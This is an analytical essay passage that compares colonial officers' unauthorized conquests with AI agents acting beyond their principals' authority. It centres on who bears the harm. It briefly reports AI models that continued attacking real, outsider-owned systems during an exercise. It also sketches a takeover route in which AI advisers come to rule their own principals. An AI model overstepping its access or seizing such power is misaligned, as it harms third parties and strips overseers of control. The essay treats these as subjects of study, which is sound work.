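# Colonized peoples as third-party victims: what colonial-officer analogies can and cannot show about AI takeover

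## Governments, frontier officers and colonized peoples: the three parties in the analogy

The great powers of the nineteenth and early twentieth centuries acquired much of their territory without any order from the capital. An officer, trader or explorer on the frontier took the land and reported it afterwards, and ministers at home then decided whether to keep it. This record suggests an analogy for AI agents. These are systems built on AI models that go beyond producing text and take actions, such as browsing, buying or running code, "with only limited human involvement" (Kolt 2026). Like a frontier officer, an AI agent acts for somebody who cannot watch everything it does. The argument is that because governments lost control of their officers, the developers and users of AI agents should expect to lose control of their agents.

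The trouble with the analogy is that the main victims were the colonized peoples. In late 1842 Sir Charles Napier, a major general of the East India Company, the chartered company through which Britain governed much of India, decided on his own authority to seize Sind, a region of today's Pakistan. Nicholas Anderson recounts the case in *Inadvertent Expansion* (2025). "We have no right to seize Scinde; yet we shall do so", Napier wrote in his journal. The following February, at Miani, his army of about three thousand beat a force nearly four times as large. Sixty-three of his men died, while the other side suffered as many as 6,000 casualties. He deposed and exiled the local rulers. The Company's directors in London passed a resolution condemning him and calling for the return of the territory, and the prime minister, Robert Peel, privately called the affair "unconscionable folly". Britain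 still kept Sind, which was the size of New York State and had nearly two million inhabitants.

So the government was embarrassed but gained a province. The heavy losses fell on people who had not sent Napier and had no say over him. The analogy is meant to warn those who give orders, but most of the victims in this history gave none, so it is not obvious what a developer can learn from it about the danger to itself.

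### Principals, agents and outsiders

A *principal* delegates a task, and an *agent* acts on the principal's behalf. In the colonial case, the principal is the government of the home country, or *metropole*, and the agent is the frontier officer. *AI Agents are not ready* summarizes the law on such relationships. The principal makes known that the agent shall act for it, the agent consents, and the principal keeps a right of control. The law then distributes liability among principals, agents and third parties. A third party, or *outsider*, is anyone the agent affects who is neither principal nor agent. In Sind, the outsiders were the local rulers, the soldiers at Miani and nearly two million inhabitants.

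Discussions of AI easily overlook outsiders. *What can the principal-agent literature tell us about AI* compares AI alignment with what economists call the agency problem, which is how to get an agent to try to do what the principal wants. Economists measure failure here by "agency rents", which capture the cost to the principal. Such a measure would count the casualties at Miani only insofar as they harmed Britain.

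Writers on AI risk also distinguish several ways for things to go wrong, and the distinctions turn on who wanted what.

*Misuse* is harm done with an AI because a person directs it to harmful ends. A fraudster who has an AI agent write and send thousands of false invoices is misusing it. The agent harms third parties by doing what the fraudster wants.

*Misalignment* is a mismatch between what an AI pursues and what somebody meant it to pursue, so the word is nearly useless unless one says whose intentions are meant. *AI Alignment*, from Australia's national science agency, CSIRO, describes AI models that were mistakenly given access to real computer systems during a cyberattack exercise. One model found evidence that it might be on the open internet, reasoned that the systems could still be part of the exercise, and continued the attack. This was misalignment relative to the testers' intentions,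 but the systems it attacked belonged to outsiders.

*AI takeover* means that AI systems gain power that humans, including the systems' own principals, can no longer contest. *Cortés, Pizarro, and Afonso as precedents for takeover* (Kokotajlo, 2020) sketches one route, in which humans with AI advisers defeat humans without them. By the end of the conflict, the advisers have become the de facto rulers, even of their own principals, and rely on the humans who obey them to put down those who do not.

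Napier's conquest fits none of the three cleanly and is better described as *overreach*, meaning that he acted beyond the authority his principal had given him. Peel's cabinet did not direct the conquest, which rules out misuse by the cabinet. "Misalignment" is a fair word for it, since it departed from what the cabinet wanted, but the cabinet went on governing Britain and Napier never contested its right to do so. The term "overreach" is useful because it leaves his motive open. An agent can overreach out of ambition or out of zeal for the principal's cause.

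### How officers conquered without orders

Anderson uses the term *inadvertent expansion* for territorial expansion that people on the periphery of a state or empire plan and carry out without authorization from the leaders in the capital. The expansion is inadvertent from the capital's point of view; Napier knew what he was doing. Anderson rejected another scholar Paul MacDonald's term, "autonomous expansion", partly because he wanted to emphasize how little control the people nominally in charge had.

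The process has two steps. In the first, unauthorized peripheral expansion, people on the spot seize or annex territory without prior authorization from their government. They need not be soldiers. Sir Stamford Raffles, a colonial official, acquired Singapore for Britain in this way in 1819, and the trader Adolph Lüderitz did the same with land in what became German South-West Africa. In the second step, subsequent central authorization, leaders in the capital learn of the acquisition as a *fait accompli*, which they can only accept or reverse. Accepting it is called *ratification*. Leaders often ratified because by then their country had spent money and lives, the public had rallied to its own side, and withdrawal looked dishonourable.

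What made the first step possible? Anderson treats it as a principal-agent problem and names two conditions, both of which must hold.

The officer, as agent, knew more about the frontier than the government, his principal, largely because of distance. When the explorer Gennadii Nevelskoi annexed the Amur Basin to Russia in 1850, a reply to a message from Saint Petersburg took at least five months. Shortly before the unauthorized conquest of Zululand in 1879, the British colonial secretary, Michael Hicks Beach, complained about his representative in southern Africa: "I cannot really control him without a telegraph." A telegraph would have solved only part of the problem, because the government still relied on the officer for information and he could slant his reports to support the action he favoured. He could also ignore orders that arrived. Thomas Robert Bugeaud, a French commander in Algeria,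 recommended burning one's instructions to avoid the temptation of reading them.

The other condition is that the agent wants something different from what the principal wants, though not necessarily out of treachery or selfishness. Anderson attributes the difference mainly to position. Ministers were far away and had to consider the whole empire, rival powers and politics at home, so a border quarrel that looked urgent to an officer responsible for one stretch of frontier looked small to them. After the conquest of Sind, Lord Ellenborough, the governor-general of India, argued to Queen Victoria that a balance of power kept the peace in Europe, but in India Britain had to remain supreme in order to survive, so measures unsuited to Europe might be necessary there. His argument was about British interests. Other officers wanted promotion, glory or valuable land. An observer cannot tell from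 overreach alone which of these motives lay behind it.

Together, these two conditions created moral hazard, the tendency to take larger risks when someone else will bear the consequences. An officer acting in the name of a great power had good reason to expect its support, even if it had not authorized his actions. The textbook remedies worked badly. Governments could not screen every candidate for a vast number of remote and often unattractive posts. They found it politically hard to punish officers whom the public was cheering, and they could not afford to monitor them across an ocean.

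In this theory, officers see colonized peoples as a threat or an opportunity, and ministers see them as a risk if they are strong enough to make a war expensive. What colonized peoples wanted for themselves plays little part. One exception is Lord Glenelg's decision, as colonial secretary, to give up the Transkei region of South Africa in 1835, which was partly a response to popular revulsion at the treatment of its people, though the supposed worthlessness of the land was another reason. Giving little attention to the wishes of the colonized is not a fault in a book that sets out to explain the decisions of governments, but it limits how far the theory can be used to describe harm to outsiders.

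### How often it happened

To test whether Sind was an exception, Anderson collected 258 cases of territorial expansion by the great powers between 1816 and 2014. He could classify 251 of them, and *Inadvertent Expansion* counts 55 of those, or 22 percent, as inadvertent. The earliest inadvertent cases date from 1818, and the last is Japan's conquest of Manchuria, complete by 1932. Britain accounts for 20 and France for 19. Sub-Saharan Africa had 24, more than any other region.

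He classified an acquisition as intentional if he found evidence that the head of government or a senior minister had ordered or authorized it in advance. He classified it as inadvertent only if a primary source, or at least two secondary sources, indicated that nobody at that level had done so.

The figures support the importance of control. Acquisitions were inadvertent in 8 percent of cases where the territory had a telegraph station at the time, compared with 38 percent where it had none. The gap shrinks to about 23 percentage points once Anderson adjusts for the year, the distance from the capital and several other factors. The telegraph was not the only factor, since ten of the 55 inadvertent acquisitions took place in territories already on the network. In Manchuria, the cause was an army that its civilian government could not command.

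The figure of "nearly one in four" is the share of completed acquisitions that began without orders. The data include only successful expansion, because conquests that an officer attempted and the capital refused left few traces in the archives. The figure therefore does not measure how often officers disobeyed or how often governments gave in to them, and quoting it as a rate of rebellion among agents is a misreading. The true share may be higher than 22 percent, as Anderson suspects, since leaders had reason to hide that they had lost control of events.

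The data include only coercive acquisitions of land that was inhabited or claimed by another political entity, so all 258 cases involve a third party. Yet none of the factors in the statistical analysis, such as telegraph lines and the power of the conquering state, measures what happened to the people who lived there. Anderson does write in *Inadvertent Expansion* that conquest without orders was no more humane than conquest with them, and that its unplanned start does not absolve any government of responsibility.

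### Who stands where when the agent is an AI

The officer, the easiest of the three parties to assign, corresponds to the AI agent. Both of Anderson's conditions can hold for such an agent. It may do a great deal that nobody checks, its own report may be the main evidence of what it did, and its goals may differ from what its principal intended. The fit is looser in other respects. No developer waits five months for a reply. The analogy also applies much less well to the officers' psychology than to the structure of delegation. Officers cared about careers and disgrace, which gave governments at least theoretical leverage over them, whereas *AI agent agency* points out that legal liability cannot discipline a model directly.

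The government's part in the analogy goes to the developer or the user. These are different parties with different interests, so anyone who claims that an agent "turned on its principal" has to specify which principal. According to *AI agent agency*, trainers, hosts, providers and users all impose rules on a model, so it can't be wholly loyal to any one of them unless somebody overrides the safeguards. In an example from *AI Agents and the Law* (2025), a user asks for an item at under $500. The agent finds it at $425 and at $450, and picks the $450 offer because the company behind the agent has a deal with that seller. The same purchase is loyal to the company and disloyal to the user. Colonial officers also had more than one master. Napier answered to both a company and a crown, and the governor-general defended what he had done while the directors and the prime minister deplored it.

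The remaining party is the colonized, and it is difficult to say who corresponds to them in the AI case. Comparisons between AI and conquest usually avoid this difficulty by treating the AI as the empire and humanity as the conquered people, as *Precedents for the Unprecedented* does with the British colonization of Australia. That version either has no government that sent the conqueror or treats it as irrelevant. Kokotajlo mentions that Hernán Cortés invaded Mexico in defiance of his superiors and defeated the force that came to arrest him, but the lesson he draws is that a small force can conquer a large society. An analogy about delegation must include the government, so the colonized need a separate counterpart, for which there are three candidates.

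The colonized peoples may correspond to outsiders in the ordinary sense, such as the owners of a computer system that somebody else's agent breaks into. In that case, the analogy describes agents that harm other people while staying broadly loyal to their principals, and the AI risk it most resembles is misuse.

Colonized peoples may have no counterpart that matters in the AI case, because the comparison is about a cabinet that could not control its own general. A developer in the same position might one day find that its agent's next unauthorized act is against the developer itself.

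The colonized peoples may instead correspond to most of humanity, because the great majority of people neither build nor direct AI systems and have about as little say over what those systems do as the inhabitants of Sind had over what Napier did.

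## Who bore the costs of unauthorized conquest in Africa

All three candidates assume that when officers exceeded their orders, Africans suffered the losses and European governments gained. Four cases provide a check on this assumption. Sir Bartle Frere, Carl Peters and Sir Frederick Lugard each began a war or an annexation that their governments had not approved. Lothar von Trotha's war in South West Africa is different. Germany already ruled the colony and Berlin sent him there to fight, so it is hard to separate what he did on his own initiative from what his superiors wanted. Because these are famous cases and not a random sample, they can show who suffered the losses when things went badly, but not what happened on average.

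### Frere and the Zulu kingdom, 1879

Frere went to Cape Town as British high commissioner, with instructions to join the South African colonies into a federation. The independent Zulu kingdom, which had a large and well-drilled army, bordered the British colony of Natal. Frere came to blame its king, Cetshwayo, for every disturbance in the region. In February 1879 The Spectator compared Frere's view of the king with an earlier generation's view of Napoleon.

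In November 1878, the colonial secretary, Michael Hicks Beach, wrote to Bartle Frere that "We cannot now have a Zulu war". The letter appears in the BBC's *Zulu The True Story*. Ministers were already worried about Russian moves towards Constantinople and Afghanistan.

Frere sent Cetshwayo an ultimatum the next month. Lord Lansdowne, a Liberal peer, described its terms in the House of Lords in March 1879, in a speech recorded in Hansard, the official record of Parliament. In June 1878 Frere had received the commissioners' award on land disputed between the Zulus and Dutch settlers, and he held it back for six months. The award gave the Zulus the land in theory but reserved the settlers' rights over it, and Frere had attached conditions. Cetshwayo had to disband his army, accept a British resident at his court, take back the missionaries who had left and surrender the men responsible for several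 "outrages". In one of these, according to Lansdowne, Zulus had taken pipes and pocket handkerchiefs from two civil engineers. Frere had also asked for more troops, and the government had refused. On 10 December he acknowledged the refusal, admitted that his force was smaller than he had thought necessary, and went ahead.

Lansdowne was an opponent, and he was attacking the cabinet as well as Frere. He complained that ministers had received alarming despatches throughout the spring and summer of 1878 and acknowledged them almost without comment. An amendment in the Commons, also in Hansard, blamed ministers for an invasion with too few soldiers after Frere and his general had warned them about the Zulus. Hicks Beach did not fully endorse a questioner's claim that Frere had begun hostilities without waiting for the government's assent. So Frere lacked permission for the ultimatum, but he had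 given the cabinet months of notice, and a firmer cabinet could have stopped him in that time.

British troops invaded Zululand in January 1879, and on the 22nd a Zulu army destroyed their camp at Isandlwana. Britain sent reinforcements and won the war. The usual estimates are about 6,900 Zulus killed and at least 3,500 wounded, against about 1,900 killed on the British side, including several hundred Africans in British service. Nobody kept a roll of the Zulu dead, so the figure of 6,900 is less exact than it looks. It also excludes deaths in the civil war that followed after the British took King Cetshwayo prisoner and divided his kingdom among petty rulers. Britain annexed Zululand in 1887 and joined it to Natal in the 1890s.

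The government censured Frere on 19 March 1879 but kept him in his post. It later gave part of his command to Sir Garnet Wolseley and did not recall Frere until 1880.

### Peters's treaties and what followed from them

In September 1884 Carl Peters, a twenty-eight-year-old historian who led a private colonial society, informed the German foreign office that he was going to East Africa and left without waiting for an answer. The reply, which the chancellor, Otto von Bismarck, had approved personally, reached Zanzibar before he did. *Inadvertent Expansion* recounts that the reply told Peters he travelled at his own risk and could not count on protection for anything he claimed. He had no orders to exceed and, strictly speaking, was nobody's agent until the German government became his principal by accepting the claims he brought back.

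Peters spent thirty-seven days in the interior and concluded at least ten treaties with local chiefs, following nearly the same procedure each time. His party asked a chief for permission to camp, spread rumours of Peters's great power, handed out rum and gifts, obtained a signature, raised the German flag and fired three volleys. Nothing in this procedure suggests that the chiefs knew they were giving up their independence. On paper, they had ceded about 140,000 square kilometres. *Bismarck and the German Interest in East Africa, 1884–1885* (2009) puts the area under the later charter at about 60,000 square miles, roughly a tenth more. The expedition was chaotic, and porters fell ill and deserted, but the one death Anderson reports is of a German member of the party.

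Bismarck decided to establish a protectorate nine days after a full memorandum reached him. Colonies had become popular with voters whose support he needed, and Britain, the only rival able to object, depended on German diplomatic help over its occupation of Egypt. In July 1885 Bismarck told Peters that the company should take what it felt confident to take, and added, "We shall see later what we can back officially." That came close to approving the company's next overreach in advance. In August five German warships entered the harbour at Zanzibar, and the sultan, who had his own claims on the mainland, recognized Germany's.

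Much heavier African losses came later. The company Peters organized and led provoked a revolt on the coast in 1888, and the German state had to put it down. The Hehe, a people of the southern highlands, fought German rule for most of the 1890s. In 1905 the Maji Maji rebellion broke out across the south, and the governor, Gustav Adolf von Götzen, created a famine to crush it. The official German figure was 75,000 African dead. Later estimates run as high as 300,000, most of whom died of hunger.

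It would be wrong to attribute the 300,000 deaths to Peters's disobedience alone. His disobedience began the colony, but that unauthorized phase was nearly bloodless. Twenty years later, when the colony had full government authority, a governor appointed by Berlin ordered the famine. Some other power might well have taken the same land during the European scramble for Africa if Peters had not.

In 1897 a disciplinary court dismissed Peters from the colonial service over the hanging of two Africans while he held a post near Kilimanjaro, rather than for defying Bismarck.

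### Lugard against Kano and Sokoto, 1903

Lugard was high commissioner of Northern Nigeria, a protectorate that Britain had declared before it controlled most of the territory. The largest power there was the Sokoto empire, whose Fulani rulers governed a mainly Hausa population through emirs in cities such as Kano. History Today's *The Fall of Kano* describes the Colonial Office as opposed to using force. After the Boer War, the public had little enthusiasm for another colonial venture.

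By the summer of 1902 Lugard's closest officers knew that he meant to march on Sokoto in the coming dry season, but he had not told the Colonial Office. Johnston (1967), in *The Fulani Empire of Sokoto*, calls the omission "unquestionably deliberate". In Johnston's account, Lugard used one subterfuge after another until it was too late to stop him, and so obtained approval for a plan that London would probably have rejected. In October a Fulani official at Keffi killed Captain Moloney, a lame and unarmed British resident, and took refuge in Kano, which gave Lugard his pretext. Less than a week after the killing, the old and hostile sultan of Sokoto died. Johnston thinks Britain could have negotiated with his successor, Attahiru, but Lugard did not wait to find out.

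The expedition was not kept entirely secret. On 9 December 1902 the Liberal politician Sir Charles Dilke asked in the Commons about an expedition in the direction of Sokoto, and pointed out that Britain had stopped paying Sokoto's ruler the roughly £1,500 a year promised in earlier treaties. Hansard (1903) records the government's position on 23 February that Lugard had authority to send a force to Katsina and, if necessary, to Sokoto. By then Kano had fallen, and the column had left for Sokoto a week earlier. The government may have given permission before the statement, but Brigadier-General Kemball, who took command on 26 January, reported in The London Gazette (1903) that Lugard had already issued instructions to occupy all three cities.

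The expedition had 40 British officers and sergeants and 800 African soldiers, most of them Hausas, with four mountain guns and six machine guns. The emir of Kano was away with half his fighting men when the attackers blew in a gate and took the city with negligible losses. The Spectator (1903) put the defenders' losses at three hundred. At Kotorkoshi, a small detachment of mounted infantry held off twelve charges and counted sixty-five bodies around its position. At Sokoto on 15 March, the machine guns fired on the massed Fulani ranks from six to eight hundred yards and killed the men around the sultan's flag. Nobody seems to have counted the dead there. Sultan Attahiru escaped, but British forces killed him and several hundred of his followers at Burmi in July.

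In a telegram from Sokoto, Lugard described the city as occupied "after feeble resistance". The colonial secretary, Joseph Chamberlain, read it to the Commons. *Northern Nigeria* (1903), a London report printed in New Zealand's Gisborne Times, called the march unopposed and named scarcity of water as the greatest obstacle. It also reported that the King and Chamberlain had congratulated Lugard.

Johnston, who had been a British official in Northern Nigeria, thinks Lugard had altruistic motives and wanted above all to end slave-raiding. Some people in the region stood to gain from that, and the Hausa population of Kano did not fight for its Fulani rulers, but this does not mean the war was necessary. Johnston also cautions that most of the evidence goes back to Lugard, who had to persuade a sceptical government before the war and justify himself to it afterwards.

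### Trotha in South West Africa: what Berlin ordered, tolerated and reversed

In January 1904 the Herero, a cattle-keeping people in what is now Namibia, rose against German rule. They had lost land to settlers and cattle to traders collecting debts. They killed about 120 German men, but their leader, Samuel Maharero, had ordered them to spare women, children, missionaries and non-German Europeans. Of the sources used here, *Die Niederschlagung des Hereroaufstandes 1903-1907* (2004), from the German parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, gives the fullest account of the chain of command.

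Berlin ordered the war and set its terms. Kaiser Wilhelm II demanded a rapid victory, and the general staff under Alfred von Schlieffen took over the campaign. They forbade the governor, Theodor Leutwein, to negotiate peace without the Kaiser's express permission. Leutwein wanted to break the Herero politically but keep them alive as labour. In May he ignored the ban and offered mercy to those who stopped fighting. The one clear act of disobedience up to that point was therefore an attempt to limit the killing. Berlin had by then decided to replace him as commander with Trotha, whose methods were known from earlier campaigns in East Africa and China.

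In August Trotha attacked the Herero at the Waterberg, a plateau where they had gathered with their families and herds. Most of them broke out towards the Omaheke desert. His troops drove them further in, occupied the waterholes along the edge and shot people who came to drink. One of his officers, Ludwig von Estorff, proposed sparing the survivors, but Trotha refused. According to the research service, historians now regard it as established that he had the full backing of the military leadership in Berlin. The general staff's official history, published in 1906, praised the pursuit and described the desert as finishing the destruction that German arms had begun.

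On 2 October 1904 Trotha went further, proclaiming that every Herero within the German borders, armed or not, would be shot, and that he would drive women and children back to their people or have his men fire on them. In an added order to his troops, which German History in Documents and Images' *Lothar von Trothas Vernichtungsbefehl (2. Oktober 1904)* reproduces, he expected them to take no more male prisoners but to shoot over the heads of women and children. The women and children would then run away, he wrote, but the only place they could run to was the desert.

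Berlin reversed this order after about two months. Reports of it had caused outrage in Germany, and the chancellor, Bernhard von Bülow, feared the effect abroad. The army had practical reasons for the reversal, since typhoid and malaria had weakened the troops, the desert front was too long to seal, and the Nama, another people of the colony, had risen in the south. In a letter to Bülow on 23 November, Schlieffen agreed with Trotha's wish to destroy the whole nation or drive it out, and objected only that Trotha lacked the means. Trotha resisted the new instructions for days and went on having prisoners shot without reporting it. The historian Günter Spraul described his conduct as insubordination verging on open revolt. The shooting order lapsed on 8 December.

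The policy that replaced it also came from Berlin. On 11 December Bülow called for "Konzentrationslager", concentration camps, to hold the remaining Herero. The army chained prisoners and forced them to work. At least 7,682 prisoners died between October 1904 and March 1907, and historians put the death rate at 30 to 50 percent. The Germans confiscated almost all African land and property during the war, and afterwards the colonial government required every African aged seven or older to wear a pass token.

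Trotha's overreach in the strict sense thus consists of the proclamation, the days of defiance and the shootings he concealed. Whether the proclamation belongs on that list is disputed. Writers who reject the label of genocide stress that he issued it without the knowledge of the civilian leadership and that the general staff left him wide discretion. *Germany's Genocide of the Herero* devotes a chapter to the Kaiser's part in the order. Some authors have denied that the order existed, but *The great General of the Kaiser* notes that the authentic text is in the Botswana National Archives. Whatever the Kaiser's role, most of the deaths occurred under policies that Berlin had ordered or allowed. The Kaiser decorated Trotha in 1905, and Trotha went home that November. The German government recognized the killings as genocide in 2021.

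### The figures side by side

The numbers below vary widely in quality. The Herero toll is the most uncertain because every estimate subtracts one doubtful population figure from another. Guesses for the pre-war population, mostly from missionaries, range from 35,000 to 100,000. Figures for the survivors, mostly from military counts of prisoners, range from 14,000 to 25,000. The extremes imply losses of between 29 and 86 percent. Epidemics had also killed many Herero in the years before the war, and it is unclear which estimates account for those deaths. German History in Documents and Images' *Lothar von Trotha’s Extermination Order (October 2, 1904)* gives 80 percent, near the top of the range.

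| Event | African dead | Basis of the estimate | Dead on the colonial side | What the government gained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zulu war, 1879 | About 6,900, and at least 3,500 wounded | Usual totals for the war; the later civil war is extra | About 1,900, including several hundred Africans | Zululand, but only in 1887 |
| Peters's treaties, 1884 | None reported | Narrative in *Inadvertent Expansion* | One member of the party | 140,000 to 155,000 km² |
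| Maji Maji rebellion, from 1905 | 75,000 to 300,000 | Official German figure; highest later estimate, with famine | About 400, nearly all African soldiers | Kept the colony |
| Kano and Sokoto, 1903 | About 300 lost at Kano, 65 killed at Kotorkoshi, several hundred at Burmi; Sokoto uncounted | Press report at the time, a count of bodies and later accounts; no overall toll | Slight | The Sokoto empire |
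| Herero, 1904–08 | 10,000 to 86,000 | Pre-war minus post-war population, at the extremes | About 1,500 soldiers in the wars against Herero and Nama, and about 120 men in the first attacks | Nearly all Herero land and cattle |
| Nama, 1904–08 | About 10,000, or half the population | Usual estimate, by the same subtraction | Counted with the row above | Nama land |
| Camps, 1904–07 | 7,682 | German records of prisoners; overlaps with the two rows above | None known | Forced labour |

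Even by the lowest plausible estimates, far more people died on the African side than on the colonial side. In the Zulu war, the most evenly matched of these conflicts, between three and four Zulus died for every death on the British side. For the Herero alone, the ratio was between six to one and more than fifty to one. The colonial side's dead were often African too, as in East Africa, so counting deaths by side understates the African share.

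African losses are recorded more vaguely than European ones because the records relied on the officers who inflicted them. Lugard reported feeble resistance, and Trotha left out the prisoners he shot. An officer who wants approval has a strong motive to understate the harm he does to outsiders. Africans had no channel of their own to the capital, so governments learned less about African losses than about their own.

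### What the principals themselves lost

People in the metropole had very different stakes. Soldiers bore the physical risk, and in South West Africa disease killed about as many Germans as combat did. Taxpayers paid about £5 million for the Zulu war and close to 600 million marks for the wars against the Herero and Nama. Peters had promised to run his colony at minimal expense, but within four years the German state was paying for a military campaign there. East Africa became Germany's largest and most populous colony, but it never mattered much as a market, a source of raw materials or a place to settle, so a German taxpayer could reasonably have regarded the whole enterprise as a loss.

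Ministers did better, and only the Zulu war hurt a government badly at the polls. Bismarck's allies had gained seats in 1884 on a colonial platform, and Peters's protectorate helped to keep that support. When the Reichstag, the German parliament, refused more money for the war in South West Africa in December 1906, Bülow dissolved it and won the election that followed. O'Connor, in *Sir Bartle Frere and the Anglo-Zulu War of 1879*, notes that the defeat by the Zulu at Isandlwana contributed to the fall of Benjamin Disraeli's ministry in 1880, though there were other causes.

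War with another great power would have been a far more serious loss, but governments could often choose which acquisitions to accept. Bismarck accepted Peters's treaties when Britain was in no position to resist. Five years later Peters claimed land in Kenya and Uganda, where a quarrel with Britain was a real prospect, and the German government turned it down. This ability to keep safe acquisitions and refuse dangerous ones helps to explain why the metropoles came out so well. The British government had no such choice in the Zulu war, because its soldiers were already fighting by the time it could respond. Even Lansdowne's motion of censure began by promising support for the defence of the colonies.

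Frere's war therefore brought a metropole closer to serious harm than any of the others did. Britain lost most of a field force while its ministers feared a conflict with Russia, the colonists of Natal spent weeks expecting an invasion, and the cabinet suffered politically. But the danger came from the Zulu army Frere had provoked. He never threatened the government that employed him, and when Disraeli's successors recalled him in 1880, he went home.

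## The view that the analogy shows loyal agents harming outsiders

On one reading of the analogy, the most important fact about officers like Frere and Lugard is that they never turned on the country that employed them. If AI agents resemble these officers, developers and users have less to fear from them than everyone else does.

The best support for this loyal-agent reading is how governments responded when they learned of a conquest. If an officer could count on his government to keep a province he conquered, he had some reason to think it wanted the province, whatever his orders said.

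### Why governments kept conquests they had not ordered

Anderson's *Inadvertent Expansion* separates the cost of acquiring a territory from the cost of governing it. By the time a cabinet heard of an unauthorized conquest, the officer had already spent most or all of the money and lives needed to acquire the territory, and nobody could get them back. A territory that had been too expensive to conquer could therefore still look worth keeping. This reasoning is partly sound, since the decision affects only future costs. But ministers also felt that withdrawal would waste what the country had already spent, which is a worse argument. William Gladstone, who sat in the cabinet that had to decide about Sind, later recalled that "the mischief of retaining it was less than the mischief of abandoning it".

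Domestic politics had the same effect. The public tended to side with its own countrymen, whoever had started the fighting, and ministers who disliked a conquest often kept quiet because their opponents could accuse them of siding with the enemy. Officers and adventurers exploited this. When Cecil Rhodes sent an expedition in 1890 to take what became Rhodesia, he recruited young men from influential families so that the British government would feel obliged to rescue them if things went wrong.

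National honour also mattered. A government with other colonies nearby feared that backing down in one place would encourage resistance in the rest. When Tsar Nicholas I learned that an explorer had annexed the Amur region without permission, he declared that the Russian flag must never be lowered where it had once been raised.

These pressures still exist. In April 2014 Igor Girkin, a former Russian intelligence officer, crossed into eastern Ukraine with 52 lightly armed volunteers and helped start the Donbas war. *Inadvertent Expansion* cites a historian and a journalist who think he was defying Moscow. The journalist, Anna Arutunyan, argues that President Putin could not drop him without looking weak to the Americans and nationalists at home. Much about those months is still unclear, but Russia had sent about 6,500 troops by August.

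Governments had one good reason to refuse territory that an officer had taken without orders, which was to deter others from doing the same, but it seldom prevailed. Punishing a popular hero was difficult, and publicly repudiating him showed that ministers had lost control of their own men. It was less embarrassing to accept the territory quickly and make some effort to hide how it had been acquired. Peters got a company to lead, and *Bismarck and the German Interest in East Africa, 1884–1885* records that Bismarck approved further expeditions at the same time as he endorsed the first claims. Others on a frontier could conclude that they too would probably be rewarded for acting without orders.

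Danger to the home country most often overrode all this. Anderson finds that leaders usually accepted a conquest when the geopolitical risk was low and refused it when they feared economic isolation, a war with a regional power or a crisis with another great power. They were warier of these risks in an unauthorized conquest than in one they had planned, because they had not chosen the time or place and had made no preparations. *Push and Pull on the Periphery* describes the condition for acceptance as "little fear of high costs", meaning costs to the great power.

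Peters is the neatest comparison because Germany accepted his claims in 1885 and rejected them five years later. His second expedition set out in 1889, nominally to rescue Emin Pasha, a German-born administrator cut off in southern Sudan. According to *Inadvertent Expansion*, Peters and his men plundered and razed villages, raided thousands of cattle and held dozens of captives. He had some of his own porters flogged and others shot, and put the rest in chains. He signed eight to ten treaties of protection, and in July 1890 Germany renounced all claims in Kenya and Uganda.

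Berlin kept the land that Peters had acquired almost without bloodshed and refused the land he had terrorized. The reasons Anderson documents for the refusal concern Britain rather than the terror. Britain regarded the Nile valley as essential to its hold on Egypt, and Germany had come to need British friendship. Bismarck told a newspaper that this friendship was worth far more than anything the expedition could achieve. Of eight refusals that Anderson explains in the book, only Glenelg's in 1835 owed anything to the treatment of the inhabitants.

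The same expedition also shows that Peters was loyal only in a loose sense. Bismarck extended a naval blockade to Peters's weapons and told local officials not to let him pass, but Peters went around them. He said that retreat would be inconsistent with national honour. He was loyal to his own idea of his country's interest, and calling that loyalty to his government is a stretch. The loyal-agent reading is easier to defend if it claims only that Peters wanted to enlarge the German empire and never tried to take any of it from Berlin.

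### How a perfectly faithful agent can still conquer

A small calculation shows why loyalty gives outsiders so little protection. The numbers are invented. Suppose a conquest brings the government a net gain of 6, after all its own costs, and costs the people who live there 100. Let *w* be the weight that the government gives to outsiders' losses, so that *w* = 1 means it counts them as fully as its own and *w* = 0 means it ignores them. The conquest is then worth

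6 − 100*w*

to the government. This is negative only if *w* is greater than 0.06. A government that cares about outsiders one twentieth as much as about its own people gets 6 − 5 = 1 and goes ahead.

If this government had a perfect agent, one that shared its values exactly, reported everything truthfully and obeyed every order, that agent would also conquer, because its principal wants conquest. Better monitoring would not prevent this, as there would be no disobedience to detect. The outsiders would still lose 100 even though there would be no agency problem in the economists' sense.

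The threshold is the government's gain divided by the outsiders' loss. If the gain were 1 instead of 6, a weight of just over 0.01 would prevent the conquest. Many colonial wars were fought over land of little value to anyone in the colonizing country. Those wars look especially damning, because very little concern for the inhabitants would have been enough to stop them.

But we can't infer *w* directly from the history, for two reasons. The first is that the calculation changes once the conquest has happened. Suppose that 60 of the 100 represents deaths that have already occurred when the news arrives, so that giving the land back would spare the inhabitants only the other 40. Keeping it is now worth 6 − 40*w*, and the threshold rises to 0.15. A government with a weight of 0.1 would have refused to order this conquest, which it would have valued at −4, but would ratify it afterwards, because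 keeping the land is now worth +2. Ratification therefore doesn't prove that the government would have given the order. Peel's cabinet fits this pattern, since Anderson thinks it would never have approved the conquest of Sind beforehand.

The other reason is that governments relied on officers for their information. If a government expects to gain 6 from a plan and gives the inhabitants' losses a weight of 0.2, it will approve the plan when an officer reports that they will lose 20, since 6 − (0.2 × 20) = 2. If the true loss is 100, the correct result is 6 − (0.2 × 100) = −14, and the government would have refused had it known. A callous government would approve even with the true figure, so honest agents would protect outsiders only where the problem is misinformation.

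A fair objection to describing this in terms of weights is that people who think conquest is simply wrong would not accept it for any gain. A government that held this view would rule out conquest, and an agent faithful to that government would refuse as well. So the example shows that outsiders' protection has to come from the principal's values or from some limit on the agent that the principal cannot remove, not that loyal agents always harm outsiders.

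### Control was not what the colonized lacked

Most colonial conquest involved no disobedience, since 78 percent of the acquisitions that Anderson could classify were intentional. These conquests would have gone ahead even if governments had controlled their officers perfectly. Some of the others might have too, since a cabinet could have ordered them later.

The timing also supports this view. In *Inadvertent Expansion*, the median year is 1874 for inadvertent acquisitions and 1896 for intentional ones. Intentional expansion surged in the late nineteenth century, during the European scramble for colonies, as telegraph cables were spreading along the world's coasts. Better communications meant fewer surprises for ministers without reducing conquest. Governments also didn't need a cable to give the order, since 75 of the intentional acquisitions took place in territories without a telegraph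 station.

Anderson judges from his case studies that conquest without orders was no more humane than conquest with them. He did not compare death tolls, so the question of which was worse remains open. He also argues in *Inadvertent Expansion* that officers could act without control on a frontier only if an empire already existed, and that governments had mostly built those empires on purpose. Napier, for example, could seize Sind because Britain already held much of India.

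Control sometimes helped outsiders, as when Berlin made Trotha drop his shooting order. But Leutwein's offer of mercy to the Herero was also disobedience, and tighter control would have made things worse for them. Whether a government's control over its agents helps outsiders depends on which of the two means them less harm.

### The Congo Free State

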